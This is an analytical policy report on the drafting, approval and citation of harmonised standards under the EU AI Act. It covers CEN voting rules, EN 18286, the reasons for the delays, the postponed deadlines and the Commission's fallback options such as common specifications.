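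The Commission used the same checklist to review all the drafts in February 2025. It found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards worked together, and with their structure and scope. It did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which problems.

Each of these faults can make compliance hard to check. If a requirement has too little detail, the provider has to make the arbitrary choices that the checklist is meant to prevent. Two overlapping standards may prescribe different tests for the same property. If there is a gap between them, each group of drafters may assume that the other has covered the missing topic. An unclear scope also makes it hard to use Annex ZA to map the draft to the Act.

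The review also gave the officials practice for the final assessment. The Commission has since looked at drafts before public enquiry too. ETUC reports that JTC 21 completed the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it for comment. An early check makes sense because a fault in a standard's scope is much harder to correct once national bodies have commented on every clause.

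### Can standards settle value judgements?

Some disagreements about AI would remain even if every test were perfect. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second meet the requirements. A perfectly accurate tool shortlists those 60 people. If the employer wants 60 people with equal numbers from each group, the tool has to replace ten qualified people from the first group with ten unqualified people from the second. A standard on bias can define both accuracy and equal selection precisely, but the tool cannot achieve both in this case, and no measurement can determine which is fairer. The job requirements may themselves reflect past discrimination, which makes the choice harder.

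Critics argue that engineers should not make choices like this. JTC 21 is unelected, outsiders cannot see most of its discussions, and citation gives its decisions legal effect. Technical skill does not answer this objection, because expertise in measuring discrimination gives no one special authority to decide how much is tolerable. Gornet finds that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid such choices, which suggests that many drafters are uncomfortable with the role too.

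Product standards have always involved value judgements. A limit on sulphur in gravel, for example, balances the cost of better rock against the risk of cracked floors. But people can see the cracks and the building's owner can sue, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that a tool made a mistake.

Another reply is that someone has to make these judgements even without a standard. The exam tool makers would still choose their weights, but nobody would require them to record the choice. This is the best argument for standards on method, though it doesn't show that the provider should have the final say.

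More specific standards for each field would bring in people who understand the consequences of an error. Doctors know more than general AI experts about the harm a missed tumour does. But a committee of doctors would be unelected, like JTC 21, and patients might weigh the errors differently from doctors.

Lawmakers can also make the decision themselves instead of leaving it to a committee. Article 14, for example, generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, a rule that anyone can read and check. Lawmakers could set a few other important limits this way, but they would struggle to set one for every use and keep them all up to date.

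A standard that sets a method leaves the value judgement to the provider, and the presumption of conformity then gives that judgement legal weight. If a cited standard contained the method in the exam example, both companies could claim the presumption, even though one tool flags six times as many honest students as the other. An authority that objected would have to show that the higher rate was not "appropriate", and neither the Act nor the standard would give it a figure to rely on.

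JTC 21 could reduce this problem without deciding what is fair. Under Article 15, providers must already declare their systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A standard could also require them to disclose the weights used to calculate those levels and the error rates for different groups, so that schools could compare exam tools before buying one. Public authorities are better placed than providers to set the limit where the people affected have no choice, such as in exams and job applications.

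## How a draft is approved and gains legal effect

JTC 21 writes the AI standards, but the national standards bodies vote on whether to approve each draft. The Commission then decides whether to cite the finished text. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to be both approved and cited.

### From working draft to publication

| Stage | Who acts | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
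| Working draft | JTC 21's working groups | Often several years |
| Preparation | National bodies, once the central office has edited the text | 4 weeks |
| Public enquiry | National bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks |
| Handling of comments | Working group, then JTC 21 | Varies |
| Formal vote | National bodies | 4 weeks (previously 8) |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC, then the national bodies | About 7 weeks after the vote for EN 18286 |
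| Assessment and citation | Commission | About 11 weeks after publication for EN 18286 |

Drafting takes up most of the time. In a note after a European Parliament session, CEN-CENELEC reported that in 2024 the Commission took an average of 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request, and the standards bodies took an average of 3.1 to 4.4 years to produce the standard.

Once a project starts, national bodies accept a "standstill", under which they may not publish a new national standard on the same subject that would interfere with the European one. After approval, a national standard may not contradict the European text or add requirements within its scope, so providers in Spain and Poland work from the same clauses.

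During the public enquiry, comments come mainly through the mirror committees, but some European organisations can send theirs directly. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet. While the vote is open, the rules forbid formal discussion of the draft in official meetings, so delegations that want to persuade others must do so beforehand or informally.

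The working group then reviews the comments and decides which changes to make. Minor corrections to the wording raise few problems, but a technical change means that the national bodies have not voted on the current text. The formal vote lets them accept or reject the revised version. After a positive vote, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC can still approve limited technical changes, but only in exceptional cases, to avoid publishing a deficient standard.

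CEN and CENELEC are making the formal vote an exception. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, from early 2027 a draft that passes its enquiry will normally go straight to publication, with a formal vote only if the committee has made technical changes. JTC 21 has had a similar option since October 2025. The committee will have six weeks after the enquiry to say what should happen next. If it doesn't answer, the central office will publish the draft.

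This will save months on drafts that nobody disputes. But it also gives a committee that is already late a reason to leave a technical fault uncorrected, because correcting it would trigger another vote. CEN and CENELEC accept that some changes can wait for a future revision. That is reasonable for an ordinary product standard, but if a cited AI standard had a fault, systems that followed it would still be presumed to conform with the Act until the standard was revised.

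An enquiry can also now start with the English text alone, and the French and German translations may arrive up to four weeks later. A small firm that needs the German version could have only eight of the twelve weeks to read it and comment.

### How CEN counts the votes

CEN-CENELEC (2026) set out the voting rules in Part 2 of their Internal Regulations. A joint committee's drafts follow the procedure of whichever body leads the project, which for JTC 21's standards is CEN. Each national member has one vote, and abstentions do not count. To approve a European standard, CEN applies two tests:

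- At least 55 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour.
- The countries in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the total population of all the countries that voted.

To approve a draft, CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes, with each country's weight set in a fixed table. JTC 21 can move a project between CEN and CENELEC by simple majority, so the voting rules for a draft could in principle change.

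CEN counts the votes twice if the Commission has ordered the standard. One count includes all members, and the other includes only "Blue-type" members, broadly those from the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA). CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces this to a 2022 amendment of Regulation 1025/2012. If the Blue-type members approve the draft, it passes, even if the full membership rejects it. If they reject it but the full membership approves it, the draft is "pending".

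Suppose Germany, France and the Netherlands oppose a draft on bias, and every other member country supports it. The three have about 84, 69 and 18 million people, or 171 million together. The 29 EU and EEA members have about 456 million people, and all 34 members have about 628 million.

| Count | Countries in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA members | 26 of 29 (90%) | 285 of 456 million (62.5%) | Fails |
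| All members | 31 of 34 (91%) | 457 of 628 million (73%) | Passes |
| EU and EEA members, if the Netherlands abstains | 26 of 28 (93%) | 285 of 438 million (65.1%) | Passes |

Nine in ten countries support the draft, but it fails the population test among EU and EEA members. The full membership approves it, mainly because the United Kingdom and Türkiye add about 155 million people to the side in favour. That would be enough if the Commission had not ordered the standard. Because the Commission ordered this one, the draft is pending, and JTC 21 has two weeks to discuss it before it goes to the technical boards. If the boards cannot agree, their Blue-type members decide by weighted vote, and the three countries that blocked the draft could block it again.

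In the last row of the table, the Netherlands lets the draft through without supporting it, because abstaining removes its 18 million people from the total. A mirror committee that is unhappy with a text but doesn't want to stop it can abstain.

Small countries can block a draft too. If the 14 least populous EU and EEA members voted against it and the other 15 voted in favour, the supporters would represent about 91 per cent of the population but have 52 per cent of the votes. The draft would fail because it needs 16 of the 29 votes. A company that wanted to stop a standard could therefore try to win over many small mirror committees, some of which have few AI experts.

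CEN's percentages are the same as those for a qualified majority in the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws. But in the Council, blocking a proposal on population takes at least four countries. CEN has no such minimum, so three countries are enough.

Most votes are probably less dramatic. VATupdate's *CEN approves EN 16931-1:2026, updating the European eInvoicing standard for ViDA* (2026) reports that a revised standard for electronic invoices passed with 17 countries in favour and none against. Those 17 are only half of CEN's members, and when turnout is that low, each country that votes has more influence on the result.

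### What the Commission does

The Commission has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but its seven observers in JTC 21 explain what the Act requires and comment on drafts. The Commission listed five from the AI Office, one from a cybersecurity unit and one from the unit that coordinates digital standards.

The Commission hopes this will help it find problems before a standard is finished. It says that when it relied on outside consultants, standards often reached the end of the process with faults that led to rejection or another round of revision.

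The Commission is using its own staff to assess the AI standards, which has a weakness because the AI Office unit that advises the drafters also helps to judge the result. An official who has spent two years helping a working group settle a clause may find it hard to reject that clause later. Outside consultants would be new to the text, but few would know the Act as well, and some might also work for AI companies. A reasonable compromise would be to give the final assessment to officials who had not attended the working group's meetings. They could come from the second AI Office unit that the Commission mentions or from the Joint Research Centre.

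The Commission has three options when the assessment is complete:

- It can cite the standard in full.
- It can cite the standard with a restriction, so that certain clauses give no presumption of conformity. It did this with cybersecurity standards for radio equipment.
- It can refuse to cite the standard, which then remains a voluntary document with no special status under the Act.

Under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must publish a standard's reference "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission can't refuse just because it would have preferred a different technical solution. But the legal requirements include open terms such as "appropriate", so the Commission still has a good deal of room for judgement.

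Member states vote on the Commission's request at the start of the process, but the Commission decides on citation without a similar vote. It used to list references to standards in the C series of the Official Journal, which contains notices and other information. After the *James Elliott* judgment, it moved them to the L series, which contains legislation, and now cites each standard through a formal decision. It also revised its template for requests and wrote guidance for officials on checking standards before citing them.

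### How EN 18286 got through

The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286* (2026). A twelve-week enquiry would have closed on 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's finished standard. If that vote took the then usual eight weeks, JTC 21 had about twelve weeks to deal with the comments and prepare the final text.

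JTC 21 could have skipped the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. It probably held one because the comments had led to technical changes, although a split between the two counts at the enquiry would have been another reason. The catalogue entries don't give the number of comments or the result of either vote, so a reader can't tell whether EN 18286 passed unanimously or narrowly, or which countries, if any, opposed it. CEN and CENELEC could publish these figures without revealing what individual experts said.

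| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation takes effect |
| 19 October 2026 | Commission announces the citation |

In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC expected the Commission to cite the text later that year. The Commission did so in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which the regulation-tracking site Digital Policy Alert lists as in force from 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, covers the 19 October announcement.

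The process took just under a year from enquiry to citation, including about three months for the Commission's part after adoption. That is quick for a new subject, and it probably helped that the officials were involved early. The citation came more than 13 months before the first high-risk duties apply, which gives providers time to set up their procedures.

Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no restriction on the citation. Any restriction would appear in the Commission's decision next to the standard's number, so a provider should read the decision before relying on a particular clause.

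### What a provider can claim

Since 14 October 2026, a provider that follows EN 18286 can claim a presumption that its quality management system meets Article 17, to the extent that the standard's Annex ZA covers that article. This assumes that the presumption extends to Article 17, which the wording of Article 40(1) leaves unclear. Following the standard does not entitle the provider to claim that its AI system meets the Act. The table shows the difference clause by clause, using the clause numbers of the October 2025 draft.

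| Clause | What a provider may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | It has the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires | The strategy has worked, and its products comply |
| 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities | It has made clear who is accountable for what | The people in those roles made the right decisions |
| 8.1 Actions to address risks | Its quality system includes risk management | The remaining risks are acceptable under Article 9 |
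| 8.4 Verification and validation | It has procedures for testing its systems | The test results are good enough for Article 15 |
| 8.5 Data management | It has procedures for handling data | The training data meet Article 10 |
| 9.4 Post-market monitoring | It has a procedure for monitoring systems after sale | It noticed and corrected a particular fault |
| 9.5 Reporting serious incidents | It has a reporting procedure | It reported a particular incident on time |

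The draft's clause on environmental sustainability goes beyond Article 17, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with that article. A provider also needs to check in Annex ZA whether the presumption extends to technical documentation (Article 11), which the Commission wanted the standard to cover.

To get the presumption of conformity from the standard, a provider has to use the edition that the Commission cited, EN 18286:2026. A company that built its procedures around the 2025 draft should compare them with the published text, since the draft never gave that presumption. If CEN and CENELEC revise the standard, the new edition will have no legal effect until the Commission cites it.

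A company selling a recruitment tool could accurately write that its quality management system follows EN 18286:2026, but it would be wrong to call the tool "AI Act compliant" on that basis. A private certificate for EN 18286 would not change this, although it might help convince a customer or an authority that the company follows its procedures.

EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems. An employer that buys the recruitment tool has separate duties as its user, and the supplier's quality management system does not fulfil them. The employer can still ask for evidence that the supplier follows the standard, which is one sign of a careful company.

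Even after the citation, providers of biometric systems such as emotion recognition software can't avoid a notified body by following EN 18286 alone. To choose self-assessment under Article 43(1), they have to apply harmonised standards for the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

### Objecting to a cited standard

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, but it must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. It can object before or after the standard is cited. If it objects before, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard.

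After citation, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The member state or Parliament sends the Commission its objection and reasons.
2. The Commission consults the committee for the law concerned, if there is one, or other experts in the field.
3. It drafts a decision to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it.
4. Member states' representatives vote on that draft in the committee that also votes on standardisation requests.
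5. The Commission adopts the decision, publishes information about it and, if necessary, asks the standards bodies to revise the text.

Suppose a market surveillance authority found that several providers had followed the clause on serious incidents but reported accidents too late because the clause was unclear. The authority's government could ask the Commission to restrict the citation to the other clauses. Providers would keep the presumption for the rest of their quality management system but would have to show in some other way that their reporting procedure complied with the Act.

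A government can object to a standard even if its own national standards body voted for it. This is useful because the national body represents whoever sits on its mirror committee, often mostly companies, while the government has to enforce the Act and deal with the people the Act is meant to protect.

Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision on an objection, and an objection does not suspend the citation, so the presumption of conformity continues while the Commission decides. Automatically suspending the citation would be unfair to companies that had relied on the standard in good faith, and would let a single government disrupt a whole market. A fixed deadline would protect the public without these drawbacks.

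Lawmakers could set one in the Commission's proposed regulation on standard-setting. The proposal would replace Regulation 1025/2012 entirely, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the existing rules on citation and objections apply to EN 18286 and to the AI standards still in preparation.

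## Why the standards are late and what has been done about it

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the Commission's first deadline for the whole set of standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research page last updated on 21 October 2026, lists everything else the Commission ordered as still in development.

### Deadlines set and missed

Informal forecasts slipped along with the official deadlines. In slides from May 2024, two consultants at Danish Standards still expected the standards in early 2025 (Hilding and Fischer 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act*). In April 2025, the month of the first deadline, ETUC warned in its newsletter of delays and said the drafts should enter public enquiry one after another over the summer.

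| Target | When set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All standards by 30 April 2025 | May 2023, in the first request | Missed, with no draft yet in public enquiry |
| Public enquiries during summer 2025 | Spring 2025, in JTC 21's plans | Missed: the first opened on 30 October |
| All standards by 31 August 2025 | June 2025, in the second request | Missed, still with no draft in public enquiry |
| Risk management draft by mid-December 2025 | November 2025, at JTC 21's plenary | Met, but the public enquiry did not end until July 2026 |
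| Key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 | October 2025, by the technical boards | One published by 21 October 2026 |

The next table gives the latest public milestone for each of the ten areas in the Commission's order, as of early December 2026. It draws mainly on a July 2026 data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, and on ETUC's newsletters.

| Area | Document | State | Latest public milestone |
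|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry finished | Enquiry closed at the end of July 2026 |
| Data: datasets | prEN 18284 | In development | Working draft planned for late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Data: bias | prEN 18283 | In development | Working draft circulated in March 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development | Enquiry planned for January 2026, when the draft also covered the next two areas |
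| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | Separate part by July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Separate part by July 2026 |
| Accuracy | Previously prEN 18229-2 | In development | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Robustness | Previously prEN 18229-2 | In development | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development | Full redraft from late 2025 |
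| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited | Citation took effect on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |

JTC 21 has reorganised the trustworthiness framework at least twice. In autumn 2025 it approved new scopes for two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 it had split the first part into three, and the data sheet no longer listed a general document on accuracy and robustness. The sheet covers only "major" projects, so JTC 21 has probably not dropped the subject, but a company preparing for Article 15 can't tell from the sheet which document to wait for.

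The supporting standards on logging, computer vision, language processing and performance measurement were also unfinished in July. So was the technical report on how the standards fit together, which JTC 21 had started partly to help companies prepare while the standards were late.

### An unrealistic deadline

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC about 23 months to deliver the AI standards. They take 3.1 to 4.4 years on average, which, counted from May 2023, would mean delivery between June 2026 and October 2027. EN 18286 arrived in July 2026, near the early end of that range, and the others have not yet taken longer than usual.

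The Commission wanted the standards ready before the Act's duties began, a date that lawmakers had not yet fixed in May 2023. This meant setting standards for an unusually hard subject much faster than normal. The normal pace is slow. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four.

### Testing the other explanations

The remaining delay seems to be mostly because the subject is new and too few people are available to write about it.

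Smith points out that the Commission ordered standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". This may explain some of the delay, since the drafts with the most existing work to build on are broadly the furthest along. The quality management group could build on ISO 9001 and the risk management group on ISO 14971, and their drafts are the two most advanced. The drafts on datasets and bias are well behind. ISO and IEC have published documents on data quality and unwanted bias, but a method for measuring bias still has to be turned into a requirement that fits the Act. Cybersecurity doesn't fit the pattern, since it is an established field and its standard is also late.

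At the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, the Commission blamed much of the delay on a shortage of experts. In its December 2025 newsletter, ETUC added "More contributions needed" to its entry on the datasets standard. CEN and CENELEC don't employ the experts, so they cannot reassign them from popular projects to neglected ones. JTC 21 has also worked on much more than the Commission ordered. Kilian and colleagues counted 33 standards under development in February 2025, and in 2026 the committee published EN 18274, on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which was not among the ten areas in the Commission's order. The people who wrote it might not have been able to write a cybersecurity standard, but every extra project takes up some of the committee's time for comments and ballots.

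The unfinished law explains only part of the delay. The drafters worked from a proposal for almost 14 months, and for nearly another year under a request based on it, so some of the early work must have been wasted. But the working drafts on datasets and bias had still not appeared in December 2025, 17 months after the Act's publication, and a late legal text can't be the main reason for that.

Reaching consensus has been slow, though it has happened at least once. In June 2025 JTC 21 held internal ballots on the quality management standard and another draft from the same working group. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports a "substantial number of comments" on both. The working group unanimously agreed on the quality management text on 14 October. In late November it was still working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on risk management,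 which ask the group to look at a point again and would take over 100 hours of meetings at 15 minutes each.

Because the drafts refer to each other, a change to one can force changes to another. The risk management draft relies on part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, whose scope kept changing. JTC 21 has a group looking for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms, and the cybersecurity experts had to agree on their text with the other working groups before submitting it. These dependencies slow the work but don't block it entirely, since CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 on its own.

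The Commission's reviews have caused some of the delay. In autumn 2025 the cybersecurity group sent officials a draft that it thought was nearly ready for public enquiry. The officials listed improvements that were needed before the text could give a presumption of conformity, and the group began what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The group planned to have a new version by Christmas and to finish dealing with comments by the end of January 2026. The standard was still in development in July.

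The officials' checks before each public enquiry also take time. JTC 21 finished the risk management draft in December 2025, but its enquiry began only in spring 2026. Whether checking early saves time overall will only become clear when more standards have reached the Official Journal.

The suspicion that some companies have deliberately slowed the work is the hardest to test. A company might gain from a delay if it expects lawmakers to postpone the duties, as they did, but it might also lose because it has to design products without knowing what the standards will require. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the quality management standard, EN 18286, by more than a year, yet that standard was still the first to be finished. The datasets draft, meanwhile, was short of contributors. Deliberate obstruction may have added to the delay on particular drafts, but the lateness of the set as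 a whole can be explained without it.

### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, stepped in twice in autumn 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's order. According to ETUC, a working group must finish dealing with the public enquiry comments on the standards the Commission ordered from it before it can start anything new.

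At their meeting on 14–16 October the boards went further, with the aim of making the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026:

- They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active. It would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".
- They allowed direct publication, with no formal vote, if the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry.

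CEN-CENELEC explained that if a draft skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Work on that version would begin immediately after publication.

Some JTC 21 experts objected. Smith describes "heated debates" in those months over working methods, participation rules and governance, and a real conflict between speed and broad consensus. A working group normally argues over a text while writing it, but under the new arrangement most members would see six important drafts only after the structure and main choices were in place. The experts most likely to count as "already active" are also those whose employers give them the most time, which favours large companies over charities and small firms.

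Postponing the comments is arguably the bigger problem. A national body might support a draft on accuracy but find that one of the tests in it gives misleading results for small groups of people. It could then vote yes and hope the next version corrects the test, or vote no and risk delaying the whole standard.

CEN-CENELEC replied that it had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and that the measures were "exceptional and temporary". It said the small group would only consolidate the drafts, the working groups would still see each one, and the public enquiry would remain open to everybody. JTC 21's chair also drew up a plan with the convenors and project leaders to take account of the experts' concerns.

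This answers the concern about access well, but the concern about influence less well. People can still comment, but a comment has less influence if the committee may put it off until after publication. The reassurance that the measures are temporary is also less convincing now, because CEN and CENELEC have since decided to make the formal vote an exception in all sectors.

CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that JTC 21 reviewed all the enquiry comments on EN 18286 before the formal vote. The objectors' main fear about enquiry comments therefore did not come true for this standard.

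The boards will almost certainly miss their target for the full set. On 28 October 2026 CEN-CENELEC posted a news item headed "Final stretch before the publication of harmonized standards", but only one standard has been published, and less than four weeks of the quarter remain. The risk management standard is the most likely to come out soon. The bias standard was still a working draft in March and still needed a Commission assessment and a twelve-week enquiry.

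It is unclear how much the measures helped. In December 2025 ETUC reported that work on the trustworthiness framework was speeding up considerably, with two enquiries planned for the new year. By July JTC 21 had divided the framework differently and finished none of it, but the drafts might have been further behind without the measures.

### New dates in the law

When the delay became public in April 2025, the Commission did not propose changing the Act. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it might offer "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. He said providers could develop high-risk systems without standards, though standards would make compliance much easier.

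Seven months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council replaced this link with fixed dates. The regulation postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the longer deadlines the most significant change for most businesses.

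The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. (The European Parliament's research page gives the adoption date as 29 May, which must be wrong.) The regulation delaying the Annex III duties entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before those duties would have begun. A careful company therefore had to prepare for the old date until almost the last moment, with no cited standard to follow.

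Lawmakers probably preferred fixed dates because they are easier to plan for. Linking the duties to the standards would also have caused an argument about how many standards were enough. In October 2026, for example, when the quality management standard had been cited but the rest were unfinished, the Commission would have had to decide whether companies had the support they needed. Anyone who wanted the duties to start later would also have had a reason to hold up the drafting. A delay in JTC 21 now shortens the time providers have to prepare, but it no longer postpones the protection of job applicants or patients.

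Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act's underlying problem is that it regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Whether or not she is right about the Act, extra time was a reasonable response to late standards, but the postponement did nothing to speed up the drafting.

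### Is there now enough time to prepare?

The best evidence on how long companies need to put the standards into practice comes from a March 2025 paper by Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations that intended to follow the high-risk standards. These included start-ups, larger companies and public bodies in fields such as finance, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. They would have had about six months under the timetable at the time, but the paper concluded that the organisations needed at least twelve.

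The interviewees also expected significant costs every year, not only when the standards came out. Some faced double regulation, because existing product law already covered their systems. The paper warns that the standards could become a barrier to market entry, particularly for start-ups. That is plausible, since a firm of five people needs much the same documentation for a recruitment tool as a firm of 4,000, and has far fewer sales to pay for it. The paper cites an estimate that between 10 and 20 per cent of AI companies in the EU develop high-risk systems.

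The companies interviewed would benefit from later deadlines, and 23 interviews cannot represent a whole industry. But asking for twelve months is not excessive, because a provider has to buy the standards, compare them with its own procedures, change its product where necessary, test it again and write up the results.

The Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027, so a standard had to be published by 2 December 2026 to give providers the twelve months that interviewees said they needed. EN 18286 was early enough, since CEN and CENELEC announced its publication 16 months before the duties begin. Providers of recruitment tools, exam software and other listed systems will have less than twelve months to apply any standard published from now on. If CEN and CENELEC published the risk management standard on 1 March 2027, for example, those providers would have nine months. If the Commission then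 took as long to cite it as it took to cite EN 18286, they would know for certain that the standard gave a presumption of conformity only about six and a half months before the duties began, which is roughly the position they were in before lawmakers postponed the deadline.

Manufacturers of medical devices and other Annex I products are better placed, because they will have their twelve months if the standards they need are published by 2 August 2027. But if CEN and CENELEC worked at the slow end of their usual pace, the last standards would arrive in October 2027, too late to give these manufacturers the full twelve months and only weeks before the Annex III duties start.

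## What can be used when a standard is missing or inadequate

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited only the quality management standard, so Articles 9 to 15 still had no cited standard. The Commission can wait for JTC 21, publish guidelines, or write the technical rules itself as "common specifications". If a standard has faults, the Commission can cite only the sound parts. In the meantime, providers have to build their products without cited standards for Articles 9 to 15.

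### Common specifications under Article 41

The Commission adopts common specifications through an implementing act, a legal act that fills in the details of a law. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this only if two conditions hold:

- The Commission has requested a harmonised standard, and the standards organisations have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights.
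- The Commission has not cited a standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to do so within a "reasonable period".

CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, so the first condition is met. The second is harder to judge, because the Act does not define a reasonable period. The risk management draft has been through its public enquiry, so the Commission could hardly say that it expects no standard. It would have a better case on bias, where JTC 21 was still circulating a working draft in March. The second condition also weakens the Commission's legal basis for stepping in as JTC 21 gets closer to finishing a standard, even if the standard will come too late for companies to use.

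Before drafting, the Commission must tell the member states' committee on standards that it considers the conditions met. It must also consult the Advisory Forum. Member states' representatives, but not Parliament, then vote on the draft, and a qualified majority against it would block it.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. For example, a company with its own bias test could disregard a cited standard and argue directly that it complies with Article 10. If the Commission had adopted common specifications on bias, the company would also have to show that its test was at least equivalent to what they require.

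Once the Commission cites a standard that covers the same requirements as its common specifications, it must repeal those specifications. Article 41 provides no transition period. If the Commission adopted common specifications on bias in autumn 2027 and cited a standard with different tests in spring 2028, a provider might have to change its testing twice within a year. The Commission could soften this by delaying the repeal or keeping the two texts similar.

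### The Commission's options

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate. It appears to have kept that position, and the postponement of the high-risk duties has reduced the pressure to change it.

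That position deals with inadequate standards better than with missing ones, because a standard that is never delivered can't fail an assessment. For missing standards, the Commission offered only guidance, which Article 96 of the Act already requires it to write for Articles 8 to 15.

| | Common specifications | Guidelines | Citation with a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful when | A standard is missing or unusable | A standard is missing, or the law is unclear | A finished standard has faults in some clauses |
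| Speed | Slower: drafting, consultation and a vote | Probably the quickest | Quick, but only once the standard exists |
| Legal force | Presumption of conformity | No presumption, and courts may disagree | Presumption for the unrestricted clauses only |
| Expertise | Officials and whoever they consult or hire | The same | JTC 21's experts |
| Accountability | Member states vote on the text | The Commission alone decides | The Commission decides; member states and Parliament can object |

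One advantage of guidelines over standards is that the Commission may use them to interpret the law. It could explain, with examples, when training data for a recruitment tool are "sufficiently representative", a question that JTC 21 has to approach indirectly. A national authority would also find it awkward to penalise a company for following the Commission's advice. But the company would still carry the burden of proof, and a court could read Article 10 differently.

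A restriction suits a standard that is mostly sound. If the finished bias standard set good rules for finding bias but let providers skip the test for any group they considered too small, the Commission could withhold the presumption from that clause alone. This is much better than rejecting the whole standard, although providers would still have to work out for themselves what to do about small groups.

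For the standards on datasets and bias, the Commission should probably publish guidelines soon and decide early in 2027 whether the conditions for common specifications are met. If it waits until the autumn to see whether JTC 21 delivers them, it will have little time to write anything with legal force before the Annex III duties begin in December.

### How a provider can show compliance without a cited standard

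*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that businesses without a harmonised standard often face costly outside assessments. Under the AI Act, this risk applies mainly to biometric systems. Providers of recruitment or exam tools lose only the presumption of conformity, but they have to justify their methods as well as their results.

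If a provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV of the Act requires its technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead and list any other standards and specifications it used. Article 17 requires its quality management system to set out how it will comply where standards do not cover every requirement. A provider can use EN 18286 to organise this work, but it has to find the technical content elsewhere.

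For a recruitment tool, the file might look like this:

| Duty | Possible starting point | Evidence worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The enquiry draft of prEN 18228 | Criteria for acceptable risk, dated before testing, with reasons |
| Data (Article 10) | ISO and IEC documents on data quality and bias | The origin of the data, and a comparison with the people the tool will assess |
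| Logging (Article 12) | The draft international standard on AI logging | Sample logs from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Trials with recruiters | How often recruiters noticed errors planted in the results |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | ISO and IEC work on measuring performance | Dated and signed test reports, with error rates for different groups |

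A draft standard is useful evidence of what specialists currently consider good practice, but it gives no presumption of conformity. An international standard helps only where its definitions match the Act's.

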